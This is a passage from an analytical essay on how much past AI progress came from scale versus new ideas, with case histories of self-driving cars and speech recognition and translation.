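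Small reductions in error rate can matter a lot on long tasks. Suppose a job has 100 steps, every step must succeed, and failures are independent. At a 1% error rate per step, a system finishes the job 37% of the time. Halving the error rate raises that to 61%, and cutting it to 0.1% raises it to 90%. These are diminishing returns in error per step, but the last improvement may be the one that makes the system usable to an employer. The calculation assumes an error rate per step, which can't be read from a loss curve. Measuring it requires running the system on the job and counting the failures.

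## Statistical studies of past progress: scale or new ideas

Training experiments hold the method fixed, but developers changed their methods while buying more chips and collecting more text, so today's models are better for several reasons. If most of the past improvement came from new ideas, that history gives little support to the premise that existing methods mainly need more resources.

### How to separate ideas from resources

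Researchers usually measure a new idea by how much compute it saves, which is the $k$ of the breakthrough test. They estimate this saving from models that developers have trained.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using their results on standard collections of Wikipedia and newspaper text. For each model they knew the size $N$, the amount of training text $D$, the publication date and the prediction error. They started from Hoffmann's scaling formula and assumed that each year of research had the same effect as multiplying $N$ and $D$ by constant factors:

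$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{a(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{b(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here $Y$ is the year of publication, $Y_0$ is a reference year, and $a$ and $b$ are the yearly rates of improvement. If a 2020 model predicts text better than a 2015 model with the same $N$ and $D$, $a$ and $b$ account for the difference in the fit. Compute is proportional to $N$ times $D$, so each year of research has the same effect as multiplying compute by $e^{a+b}$.

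By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. If that trend held from 2014 to 2023, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 22,000. Over the same period, the compute developers used grew about a millionfold, which is a little under two-thirds of the combined growth in compute and efficiency on a logarithmic scale. A separate calculation attributed 60 to 95% of the performance gains to scaling and 5 to 40% to algorithms.

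Ho and colleagues noted that they never observed a saving of 22,000 times, or even 10,000, in their data. Their equation also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any date. Anson Ho later called this assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which also reports an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower. With updated data, the interval around the central estimate of roughly threefold a year widened to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

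### Why the yearly rates disagree

Later studies give very different rates, partly because they measure different things.

| Study | What it measures | Yearly saving in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Ability across many tests, most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
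| Same study, alternative method | Ability across many tests, most efficient models | 9× | 3–40× |
| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) | Cost of matching an earlier model, 2023–2025 | 16× or 60× | 2–200× around a best guess of 20× |

The first row converts the halving times into yearly factors. MIRI's range is the essay's 80% interval for the following year, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

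The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues measured progress with 38 tests of ability instead of text prediction. Most tests are useful for only a year or two before models score close to the maximum, so the researchers placed 179 models and all the tests on one scale. A model's expected score depends on the gap between its ability and the difficulty of the test. To separate the effect of new ideas from that of compute, the researchers estimated how much ability extra compute adds when the method stays the same. They used three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with several sizes built with the same method.

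If ability at fixed compute improves by $g$ a year, and each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute adds $s$, then the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of $e^{g/s}$ each year. The central values were $g = 0.297$ and $s = 0.168$, which give a factor of about 6. But $s$ was 0.20 for the Llama 2 models and 0.12 for the Llama 3.1 models, and the corresponding estimates were 4× and 20×. A modest difference in the measured effect of compute therefore leads to a fivefold difference in the estimated contribution of new ideas. Nobody knows why $s$ is so low for the Llama 3.1 models.

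The estimated rate of progress also depends on the chosen target. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found that the compute needed for image recognition halved every 7.7 months when the target was 60% accuracy and every 0.67 months when it was 88%. If the second rate held for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 250,000, which is not believable as a trend.

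In an essay, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked how quickly later developers can match an ability that others have already achieved. For each level of a widely used index, MIRI drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The median slope showed the compute needed falling by a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average gave a factor of about 60. The factors for individual levels ranged from 2 to about 30,000.

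Catching up can be much faster than advancing the frontier, because a developer can train a small model on a large one's answers, which is called distillation. Most estimates leave out the compute spent on the large model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of an earlier model's performance with about 3% of that model's training compute. In the discussion of *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* on the forum LessWrong, a critic added that later models are more likely to have been tuned to do well on the tests. The critic also suspected that two inefficient models had driven the result. Removing them lowered the weighted average to 44× but left the median at 16×, so that suspicion was wrong.

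Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI essay is that efficiency improves about 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. He finds even that figure odd, because it would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, although the two designs are not that different.

### One old idea used at larger scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the missing savings by training small language models with and without the main design changes of the period. Most changes each saved less than half the compute. Together, all the changes they tested, including the transformer, reduced compute by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate savings.

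The large savings appeared only as compute increased. To reach an easy target, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading design for text before 2017. To reach a harder one, it needed 29 times less, and extending the two designs' curves to 2023 levels of compute gave a saving of 352 times. Including Chinchilla's better split of compute between model size and training text (3.7 times), along with smaller improvements, brought the total to about 3,360 times. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

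If this is right, much of the progress measured in a given year involved no new idea that year. Developers adopted the transformer once, and its advantage over the LSTM grew as they bought more compute. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of transformers that use "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the network for each word. The efficiency of a series of ever larger models of this kind improves by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but shows no growth when measured against an ordinary transformer, because the advantage stays at twofold.

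However, the largest models in these experiments had under 30 million parameters, and the result depends on extrapolating the LSTM curve across about five orders of magnitude of compute. A small error in the curve's slope would change the result a lot. Epoch AI also doubts that scale is the whole explanation, because models had recently kept improving without much growth in training compute. Better data would explain that more easily than scale would.

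### New data, few new ideas

Most of these studies count better data as algorithmic progress, since a model that learns more from the same number of words looks more efficient whatever the reason. Beren Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), argues that better data accounts for most of this progress. He compares Meta's Llama 2 with Qwen3, a later Chinese model. Their designs are almost the same, but Qwen3 performs far better, which he attributes to training text that is much closer to the tasks used to test models. Developers also pay experts large sums to write questions and worked answers for training. Millidge admits that he relies more on experience than on detailed evidence, and that reinforcement learning has brought real algorithmic gains.

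He also suggested settling the matter by training old and new designs on old and new data to see which change helps more. Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, Han, published such an experiment in September 2026 as *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined publicly known model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, and scored the results on ten fairly easy tests. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, the newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Both together cut it by a factor of about 15, well short of the 44 that multiplying the two separate gains would give.

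This is the best direct evidence for Millidge's view, but the models were tiny. Small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, so careful selection probably helps them more than it helps large ones. Patel and Han also think that much of the research on model design kept huge training runs from breaking down, a benefit that hardly appears in small runs. Most of the newer collections were better selections from the same web archive, so progress from this source is limited.

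A rougher calculation in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives data similar importance. Training a model to GPT-2's standard cost about $43,000 in 2019, while a recent project called nanochat did it for $73, about 600 times less. The essay tentatively divides this reduction into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from software tuned to the hardware and 8× from better data.

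Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* argues more broadly that every major advance in language models opened up a new source of data. Deep networks used ImageNet's labelled photographs, transformers used the web, human feedback used people's judgements about good writing, and reasoning training used results from automatic checkers such as calculators and compilers. The essay also argues that the underlying mathematics mostly existed by the 1990s.

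That history can support either answer to the question of whether existing methods are enough. More and better data counts as incremental improvement, which supports the premise. But someone had to find a practical way to learn from each new source, and more data from a source doesn't help a method that can't use it.

### Three ideas put to the breakthrough test

The table gives rough estimates of the compute saved by three of the ideas that separate the methods of 2015 from those of 2026. The last column assumes, as before, that affordable compute doubles every year. If it grew about fourfold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use, the waits would be half as long.

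| Idea | Estimated $k$ | Wait for the older method |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, by Ho's 2024 fit | 7.2 (3.3–45.7) | 3 years |
| Transformer, by Gundlach's curves at 2017 compute | 77 | 6 years |
| Transformer, by the same curves at 2023 compute | 352 | 8 years |
| Human feedback, by people's preferences | About 135 | 7 years |
| Reasoning training, by early test results | About 10 | 3 years |

The transformer is the strongest candidate for a breakthrough, at least for large models. For the small models of 2017, it was closer to good engineering. If an LSTM needed 352 times the compute, matching GPT-4 would have cost more than $35 billion instead of $100 million, and no developer could have paid that in 2023. An LSTM also processes a passage one word at a time, so it makes poor use of chips that do thousands of calculations at once.

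Human feedback is harder to classify. The figure of 135 comes from a 2022 experiment at OpenAI, in which Long Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human judgements to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Both models were first trained on about the same amount of text, so the ratio of their sizes is roughly the ratio of compute. The small model had learned to answer requests, where GPT-3 often just continued the text, but it had not acquired GPT-3's knowledge. Human feedback is therefore better described as a new kind of training data that made existing ability usable, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reasonably lists it among the changes that a measure of efficiency doesn't capture.

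Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training produced a gain of roughly 10× in early reasoning models on tests of science and mathematics. A gain of that size would make reasoning training incremental, but the estimate leaves out the extra compute these models use for each answer, and it comes from tests on which older models already did fairly well. Nobody knows how large a model without reasoning training would have to be to solve the hardest competition problems, and $k$ may be far higher there. Ho and colleagues (2025) found that the best models improved almost twice as fast after the spring of 2024, and that every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. However, the acceleration began some months before the first of these models, and the detection method wrongly found an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

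None of these savings is enormous alone, but the methods of 2015 lack all three. Multiplying the estimates suggests that those methods would need roughly 10,000 to 500,000 times as much compute, or 13 to 19 doublings. The product mixes different tasks and probably overstates the total, since savings tend to overlap. Even a tenth of it would be a very large increase over the compute developers already use. The record is therefore evidence against the claim that the methods of 2015 would have been enough, but it is much less informative about the same claim for the methods of 2026.

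### The bitter lesson and a rival explanation

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that simple methods that can use growing computing power eventually overtake programs built on human knowledge of a subject. He generalized from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where researchers had repeatedly tried to build in such knowledge. This helped at first, but then progress slowed, and simpler methods did better. He named search and learning as the two methods that could use more computing power in this way.

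"The Bitter Lesson" is about which ideas last, though people often cite it as proof that scale is all that matters. Sutton argues that the ideas that last are general methods whose advantage grows with compute, and the transformer fits that description well. His examples show that adding expert knowledge is usually a poor long-term strategy, but they don't show that a field can stop looking for better general methods.

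Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022, with later notes) comes closer to the strong reading. He describes the improvement in deep learning as "almost entirely due to hardware and making better use of hardware". When he reread old papers, he found many that had the right idea years early but failed for lack of data and compute. He also thought automated searches for better network designs had been a waste compared with enlarging a standard one. But the same review mentions diffusion models, which took over image generation after 2020 and which he says nobody had expected. "Making better use of hardware" also covers much of what others would call new ideas.

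David Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, offers a different explanation in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024). He attributes the rapid progress in machine learning to researchers sharing their data, sharing code that others can run immediately, and competing on public tasks with an agreed score. Anyone can then copy the best current result within days and try to improve it. On this account, compute matters, but the field would have moved much more slowly with the same chips if researchers had kept their work private.

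Donoho's explanation fits the years of ImageNet and the open language-model papers well. It fits the period since about 2023 less well, because the leading companies stopped publishing how they trained their best models and progress did not slow. Sharing may still matter inside those companies, and among the developers of open models who follow them. Dividing past progress statistically among its sources cannot test his explanation, because good habits of sharing would raise the yearly rate for both algorithms and data.

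### When scale and ideas need each other

A percentage split between scale and ideas also depends on a convention for crediting gains that require both. Suppose an old method scores 10 points with little compute and 20 with a lot, while a new method scores 12 and 50. The total gain is 40 points. If the new method comes first, it adds 2 points and the compute adds 38. If the compute comes first, it adds 10 points and the new method adds 30. Ho and colleagues (2024) used Shapley values, which average over the possible orders. In this example, they would credit 24 points to compute and 16 to the new method. That is a fair way to divide the credit, but 28 of the 40 points appear only when both are present.

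Some ideas would also have looked like failures if researchers had tried them too early. Epoch AI suggests that human feedback and reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. Conversely, Alex Paino, who worked on training GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described many changes that looked good in small runs but not in large ones. Researchers therefore have to do a large run to find out whether an idea works at scale. A shortage of compute would slow the search for new methods as well as the scaling of old ones, and cheaper compute may lead to breakthroughs that nobody could have recognised before.

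## Case history: self-driving cars

The history of self-driving cars helps test the argument's later premises, which concern useful tasks and whether people hand them over to machines. Companies announced dates for driverless cars, regulators collect mileage data, and the task of driving has barely changed in twenty years.

### From a desert race to an empty driver's seat

In March 2004 DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, offered a million dollars to the team whose vehicle could drive itself fastest across about 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. Fifteen vehicles started, and the best, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after 7.4 miles. When DARPA repeated the race in October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's Stanley won in just under seven hours. Stanley's laser scanners found flat ground just ahead, and its software learned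 from the camera's view of that patch to recognize similar ground further away. In November 2007 DARPA moved the contest to a disused air base laid out like a town, where vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other moving cars. Six of the eleven finalists completed the course.

Google hired several of the engineers and started its own project in 2009. By October 2010 its cars had covered 140,000 miles, with a person always ready to take over. In 2015 Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through Austin in a Google car. The project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. In October 2020, thirteen years after the mock town, Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area.

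The reports that California required from companies testing on its roads partly explain the wait. Google's cars averaged 1,244 miles between takeovers by the human driver in the first report, which ran to November 2015. That average rose to 5,128 in 2016, 5,596 in 2017 and 11,017 in 2018. Companies decided for themselves which takeovers to count, so the figures are rough. They still indicate fast progress towards a distant target, since American drivers have about one police-reported crash per half a million miles.

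### Forecasts that missed

| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Elon Musk, Tesla: complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla began carrying passengers without a safety monitor in January 2026 |
| August 2016 | Ford: a mass-produced car with no steering wheel, for ride services, by 2021 | Argo AI, the developer Ford had backed, closed in 2022, and the car never appeared |
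| September 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft: self-driving cars will provide most Lyft rides within five years | Human drivers still provided almost all of them in 2021 |
| November 2017 | General Motors: driverless taxis in large cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise opened driverless rides to the public in San Francisco in 2022 |
| March 2018 | Waymo: up to 20,000 Jaguars in the first two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | About 70,000 paid rides a day in 2026 |
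| April 2019 | Musk: over a million robotaxis in 2020 | None in 2020 |

Musk's forecast of when a first service would start was off by eight years, and General Motors' was off by three. Forecasts of volume were much less accurate, and in 2026 Waymo was still providing only about a fourteenth of the daily trips it had planned for. The table is a selection of famous wrong forecasts, and some insiders were more careful. Chris Urmson, who then led Google's project, said in March 2016 that the wait might be three years in some places and thirty in others, a forecast that has held up well. Leech and colleagues, who reviewed research up to January 2023, still judged self-driving cars to be "around the bar of practicality" after ten years of tests on public roads.

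In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car then pulled over to the kerb, which is sensible after most minor collisions, but she was trapped underneath and it dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

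### Driverless service at the end of 2026

Waymo operates in 15 American markets and gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week, ten times as many as in May 2024, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Waymo doesn't publish its fleet size by city, but Bloomberg estimates that it has more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix (reproduced in Herger 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). The ten largest fleets in those estimates add up to at least 3,600 cars.

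Tesla started later but is growing quickly. It had 42 vehicles on the Texas register of driverless cars in late May, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026), and by 17 November it had 1,507 to Waymo's 1,321. A registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers, though, and distance is a better guide to experience. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, puts Waymo at over 200 million autonomous miles. Tesla's claimed 10 million may include miles with a supervisor in the car.

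China's largest operator is Apollo Go, which belongs to the search company Baidu. By October 2026 it was present in 30 cities, and its cars had driven more than 390 million kilometres (about 240 million miles) in autonomous mode, according to 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, a report on Baidu's quarterly results. The 30 cities include some, such as London, where Apollo Go is still testing. Apollo Go's rival Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and aimed to have 3,500 by the end of the year, according to Pony AI's stock-exchange filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026).

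### What happens between the sensor and the brake

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 30 miles an hour towards a parked van, and a pedestrian is walking behind the van towards the road. The car's cameras record colour and texture. Its lidar sends out laser pulses and times their echoes, and an echo after 200 nanoseconds means an object is 30 metres away. Its radar measures speed directly and works in fog. The perception software combines these signals into a list of objects, each with a position, size, heading and speed. Most companies also match the scene to a detailed map made beforehand.

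The next step is to predict what everyone will do. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental Waymo model that takes five seconds of past movement, along with the road layout and traffic lights, and predicts the next eleven seconds for eight road users at once. Much like a language model, it chooses one token after another. Each token is a small movement, chosen to take into account what the other road users have just done. Running the model repeatedly gives different futures, and the pedestrian may stop in some and step out in others.

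Planning means choosing the car's own path. In the simulations by Baniodeh and colleagues, the model generates 128 candidate paths for the car, and the planner picks the path $i$ with the lowest value of

$$\bar{d}_i - \alpha\,(P_i - \bar{P})$$

where $\bar{d}_i$ is the path's average distance from the other candidates, $P_i$ is its progress along the route, and $\bar{P}$ is the average progress. The planner therefore prefers typical paths to eccentric ones, and a larger $\alpha$ makes the car more assertive. The simulated car follows the chosen path for only a tenth of a second, about 1.3 metres at this speed, and then the whole calculation starts again.

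### Sensors, data and model designs

The spinning lidar on most of the cars that finished the 2007 race cost about $75,000, more than the cars themselves. Waymo said in 2017 that it had cut the cost of its own lidar by 90%, and in late 2024 the Chinese manufacturer Hesai announced one for under $200. Hesai's device is for driver assistance and has a much narrower view than a rooftop unit, so its price isn't directly comparable with the $75,000. Waymo has also reduced the number of sensors, from 29 cameras and five lidars in its fifth-generation system to 13 cameras and four lidars in its sixth. Lidar measured distances that software in 2007 could not reliably work out from images, and its falling price later made large fleets affordable.

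Tesla relies on cameras alone. Musk argues that people drive by sight. Cameras are also cheap enough to put in every car Tesla sells, so the company records far more driving than any taxi fleet. The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* describes Tesla's system as an "end-to-end neural network" trained on video of human driving, which means one network covers the steps from image to steering. Tesla's progress since January 2026 suggests that data and newer networks can partly replace lidar. But its unsupervised service came more than five years after Waymo's, and nobody has yet published a comparison showing whether it is as safe.

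O'Reilly's *Untapped opportunities in AI* attributed Google's success, including its car, to enormous data sets, careful data preparation and fairly standard learning methods. Maps are also a form of data, and the essay added that the cars would be lost without a high-resolution one. The method therefore suited everyday roads in rich countries better than unsurveyed places.

Simulation can produce situations that real cars rarely encounter. The Straits Times reports that Baidu's new simulator can generate up to 100,000 kilometres of driving a day, with artificial camera and lidar signals. Baidu compares that to three years of road tests, which must mean tests by a single car covering about 90 kilometres a day. Apollo Go's real fleet drove about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter of 2026, or 370,000 a day. Since the fleet already covers more distance, the simulator is useful because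 it lets engineers choose what happens on the road. Pony.ai uses simulation for reinforcement learning and says only this method can take its software beyond the limits of recorded human driving.

Neural networks replaced much of the hand-written perception software in the 2010s. Waymo published transformer-based models for predicting traffic in 2022 and 2023, when it had already been running a public driverless service for over a year. The service may not have needed transformers to start, although publication dates are only a rough guide to what software the cars used.

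### Waymo's scaling study

Baniodeh and colleagues tested whether driving models improve with resources as predictably as language models do. They used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers and trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. The best loss at each compute budget $C$ fitted the familiar form

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + L_\infty$$

with a negative $b$, so the loss fell towards a floor, $L_\infty$. With ten times the compute, the best model was roughly four times larger and trained on nearly three times as many examples.

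With the same training compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed correspondingly more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs many miles of it to learn about anything else. Small models suit cars because they run quickly on limited hardware. The researchers also found that the model learned as much about driving Waymo's car from ten miles of watching another road user as from two or three miles of a human driving it.

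A lower prediction error doesn't guarantee good driving, because a car's own mistakes change what it faces next. In a more direct test, the models drove a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time, and the number of failures fell as training compute rose. This is the best evidence so far that scaling helps with driving itself. A failure meant a collision, or progress much faster or slower than the human driver's, so the count partly measures how closely a model imitates people.

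The compute budgets varied by little more than a factor of a hundred, too narrow a range to establish a law for simulated failures. It is also unclear how much of the floor reflects real unpredictability in traffic, because the data set was limited, its examples overlapped, and the models received a summary of the scene instead of the raw sensor data. That summary may leave out details such as a pedestrian's glance over the shoulder.

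### If one mile in a million holds a surprise

The long tail is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose one mile in a million contains a hazard unlike anything in ordinary driving, and that there are 1,000 equally common kinds, such as a mattress falling from a lorry or a police officer directing traffic with a torch. Each kind then turns up about once in a billion miles. If developers want several examples of each, they need to drive:

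| Miles driven | Average sightings of each kind | Kinds never seen | Kinds seen fewer than three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 0.2 | 819 | 999 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 368 | 920 |
| 5 billion | 5 | 7 | 125 |
| 15 billion | 15 | 0 | 0 (with 96% probability) |

The first row is roughly the total distance Waymo has driven. Five billion miles would give an average of five sightings of each kind of hazard, but an eighth of the kinds would still have turned up fewer than three times by chance. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, five billion miles would take 37 years, or about five if the mileage doubled every year. Real hazards also differ in frequency, so the rarest would take longer still.

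A developer can shorten the wait by simulating hazards or by training models to handle new hazards that resemble familiar ones. It can also keep cars off difficult roads, or let them stop and ask a person for help. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that Waymo's remote staff helped its cars 161,824 times in one quarter, about once every 200 miles. Most of these calls were to get a stuck car moving, but they make remote help a bottleneck task whose cost grows with mileage.

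Some failures involve common hazards. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymos drove into a freeway construction zone in California. The next day, another tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the state barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and that Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. According to Waymo, the construction-zone encounters caused no collisions or injuries. Similar incidents had occurred in May, and the training data in Waymo's scaling study included construction zones. Having examples of a hazard in the training data is evidently not enough when each construction zone has a different layout and the car arrives at freeway speed.

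### The crash record

The most useful peer-reviewed evidence comes from Waymo itself. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano, John Scanlon and colleagues at the company compared Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers. The paper covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with no human driver, up to January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the reports that federal rules require, and estimated human crash rates from police records for the same areas and the same types of road and vehicle.

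Waymo's cars were in fewer crashes than human drivers that caused an injury, set off an airbag or led to a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87 to 99%) and airbag crashes were 91% less frequent (76 to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less frequent. None of the eleven crash types was significantly more frequent for Waymo's cars.

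These differences are too large for chance to explain, and others can check the method because the crash reports are public. But Waymo's employees chose the benchmark, and the data end before the company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. The 96% figure therefore can't be assumed to hold on the roads where California intervened a year later.

Deaths are harder to compare because they are so rare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower than that of American drivers, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. If the two rates were equal, the chance of no deaths in $m$ miles would be $e^{-1.09m/10^8}$, which falls to 5% at 275 million miles.

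Insurance premiums give a rougher outside estimate of the risk. According to Pony.ai's filing, insuring one of its newest robotaxis costs about 40% as much as insuring a taxi with a human driver, down from about 50% in 2025. The company reports these figures itself, but an insurer that misjudges the risk loses money.

### Why a working car spread slowly

Steady improvement produced a driverless taxi, and it is hard to name a single discovery after 2007 that made it possible. This supports the idea that incremental gains can add up to a new ability. It is weaker support for the claim that the methods of 2015 were enough, because developers kept changing their networks and nobody has estimated how much more data or compute the older networks would have needed to run today's service.

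The sceptic's case is stronger on the last two premises. Waymo's 33.3 million miles in California came to about 0.04% of all driving in the state that quarter, six years after its first public driverless rides. Hubbard found that the cars had no passenger for 47.9% of those miles, which raises the cost of every paid trip. Pony.ai made an operating loss of $68.7 million in the same quarter, on revenue of $44.6 million. Waymo also expands district by district. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an October round that extended service in Los Angeles as far as Torrance and in Nashville as far as the zoo. The company has to prepare each area and, in California, also get permission. A regulator can reverse the process within days, as happened to both Cruise and Waymo. Driverless taxis therefore don't yet meet even the narrow definition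 of transformative, which requires practically irreversible change.

Other uses of machine learning may spread faster than self-driving cars. A driving error can kill someone who never agreed to the risk, which justifies permits and a very high standard of reliability. Expanding the service also requires more cars. A translation program faces neither constraint, and a user can correct a clumsy sentence. Driving is also an unrepresentative case, because people study it partly for its famous missed deadlines, while projects that failed quietly leave little record. Sensors, data and network designs improved together in the same cars, so this history can't show how far any one of them would have got alone.

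## Case history: language processing

Language software avoids most of the obstacles that slowed driverless cars, so its history better shows what rising performance can do when little else limits a technology's use.

### Speech recognition since 2015

In 2015 the best speech recognisers got about 6 to 7% of words wrong when one person spoke into a good microphone with no background noise. With noise, other voices or a poor microphone, they got about 30% wrong. These percentages are word error rates, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Open Philanthropy recorded them in its conversation with Olah, Amodei and Steinhardt, along with a guess that people might use speech recognition much more widely if errors fell about fourfold. A fourfold drop would bring the rates to roughly 1.6% for clean speech and 7.5% for noisy speech.

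In *Deep Speech 2* (December 2015), Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues at Baidu used a single network to turn sound into letters, in place of the usual chain of hand-built components. They cut their previous system's English error rate by up to 43%. They had 11,940 hours of transcribed English speech, up from about 7,000, and their models did nearly eight times as much computation per example. Faster code also let them finish experiments in days instead of weeks, so they could try more designs.

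Some of those designs greatly reduced errors without making the network larger. Among networks with 38 million weights, one with a single recurrent layer (a layer that carries information from one moment of the recording to the next) got 13.6% of words wrong on a development set. One with seven thinner recurrent layers got 9.5% wrong. It also used batch normalisation, a recent technique that keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range.

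Training data then grew much faster. In 2022, Alec Radford and colleagues described OpenAI's Whisper, a standard transformer trained on 680,000 hours of audio, almost 60 times as much as Deep Speech 2. On LibriSpeech, a widely used collection of audiobook recordings, Deep Speech 2 had an error rate of 5.3% on the clearer recordings and 13.3% on the harder ones. NVIDIA reported 1.6% and 3.1% for its Canary-Qwen model in 2025, so error rates on speech read aloud have fallen by a factor of three to four.

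Other recordings are much harder to transcribe. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) maintain the *Open ASR Leaderboard*, a public ranking that covered 86 systems in March 2026. *FFASR* (2026) compares 24 systems on speech recorded at different distances from the speaker, *Responsible ASR* (2026) uses calls between customers and service agents, and *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) includes recordings from a microphone across a room while other people are talking.

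| Recording | Word error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone near the speaker | 3.8–5.4%, mean 4.4% | *FFASR* |
| Eight English test sets, including meetings and financial calls | 5.4% (best system) | Srivastav and colleagues |
| English recordings longer than 30 seconds | 7.3% (best system) | Srivastav and colleagues |
| Customer-service calls, open models | About 28% in English, 43% in Hindi | *Responsible ASR* |
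| Distant microphone, other people talking | 38.7–94.9% | *Beyond Word Error Rate* |

The last two rows are no better than the 30% of 2015, although these tests may be harder than those the researchers had in mind then. Some failures are also odd. Google's Gemini returned no text within 30 seconds for 67 of the 100 clips with background talk, and its error rate on the other 33 was 40.3%. *FFASR* found that some systems produce whole sentences from audio that contains only noise.

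Better training data should help with the customer calls, because the open models were trained mainly on recordings of people reading aloud into good microphones. Recognizing speech from a distant microphone is partly a sensing problem. If noise drowns out a consonant, a larger model can only predict it from the context, while a closer microphone would record it.

The forecast of wider use has come true, since dictation, automatic captions and meeting transcripts are now routine. It is less clear how much of that is due to lower error rates, because smartphones and cheap computing spread over the same years.

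### From grammar rules to general language models

The first translation programs followed rules that people wrote. In a 1954 demonstration, a program from Georgetown University and IBM translated selected Russian sentences into English using 250 words and six grammar rules. Later programs of this kind worked well on narrow material, such as Canadian weather forecasts, but ordinary text has too many exceptions and ambiguous words. In 1966 ALPAC, a US government advisory committee, concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and twice as expensive as human translation. Faster computers would have improved the speed and cost without supplying the missing rules.

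The statistical method was a new idea. In 1990 Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM proposed that a program should translate a French sentence $f$ by looking for the English sentence $e$ with the highest value of

$$P(e)\,P(f \mid e)$$

The first factor is the probability of $e$ as a piece of English, which the program estimates from English text. The second is the probability of $f$ as the French version of $e$, which it estimates from existing translations in the bilingual records of the Canadian parliament. For "J'ai faim", a word-by-word estimate of the second factor may be higher for "I have hunger" than for "I am hungry", but the first factor is much higher for "I am hungry".

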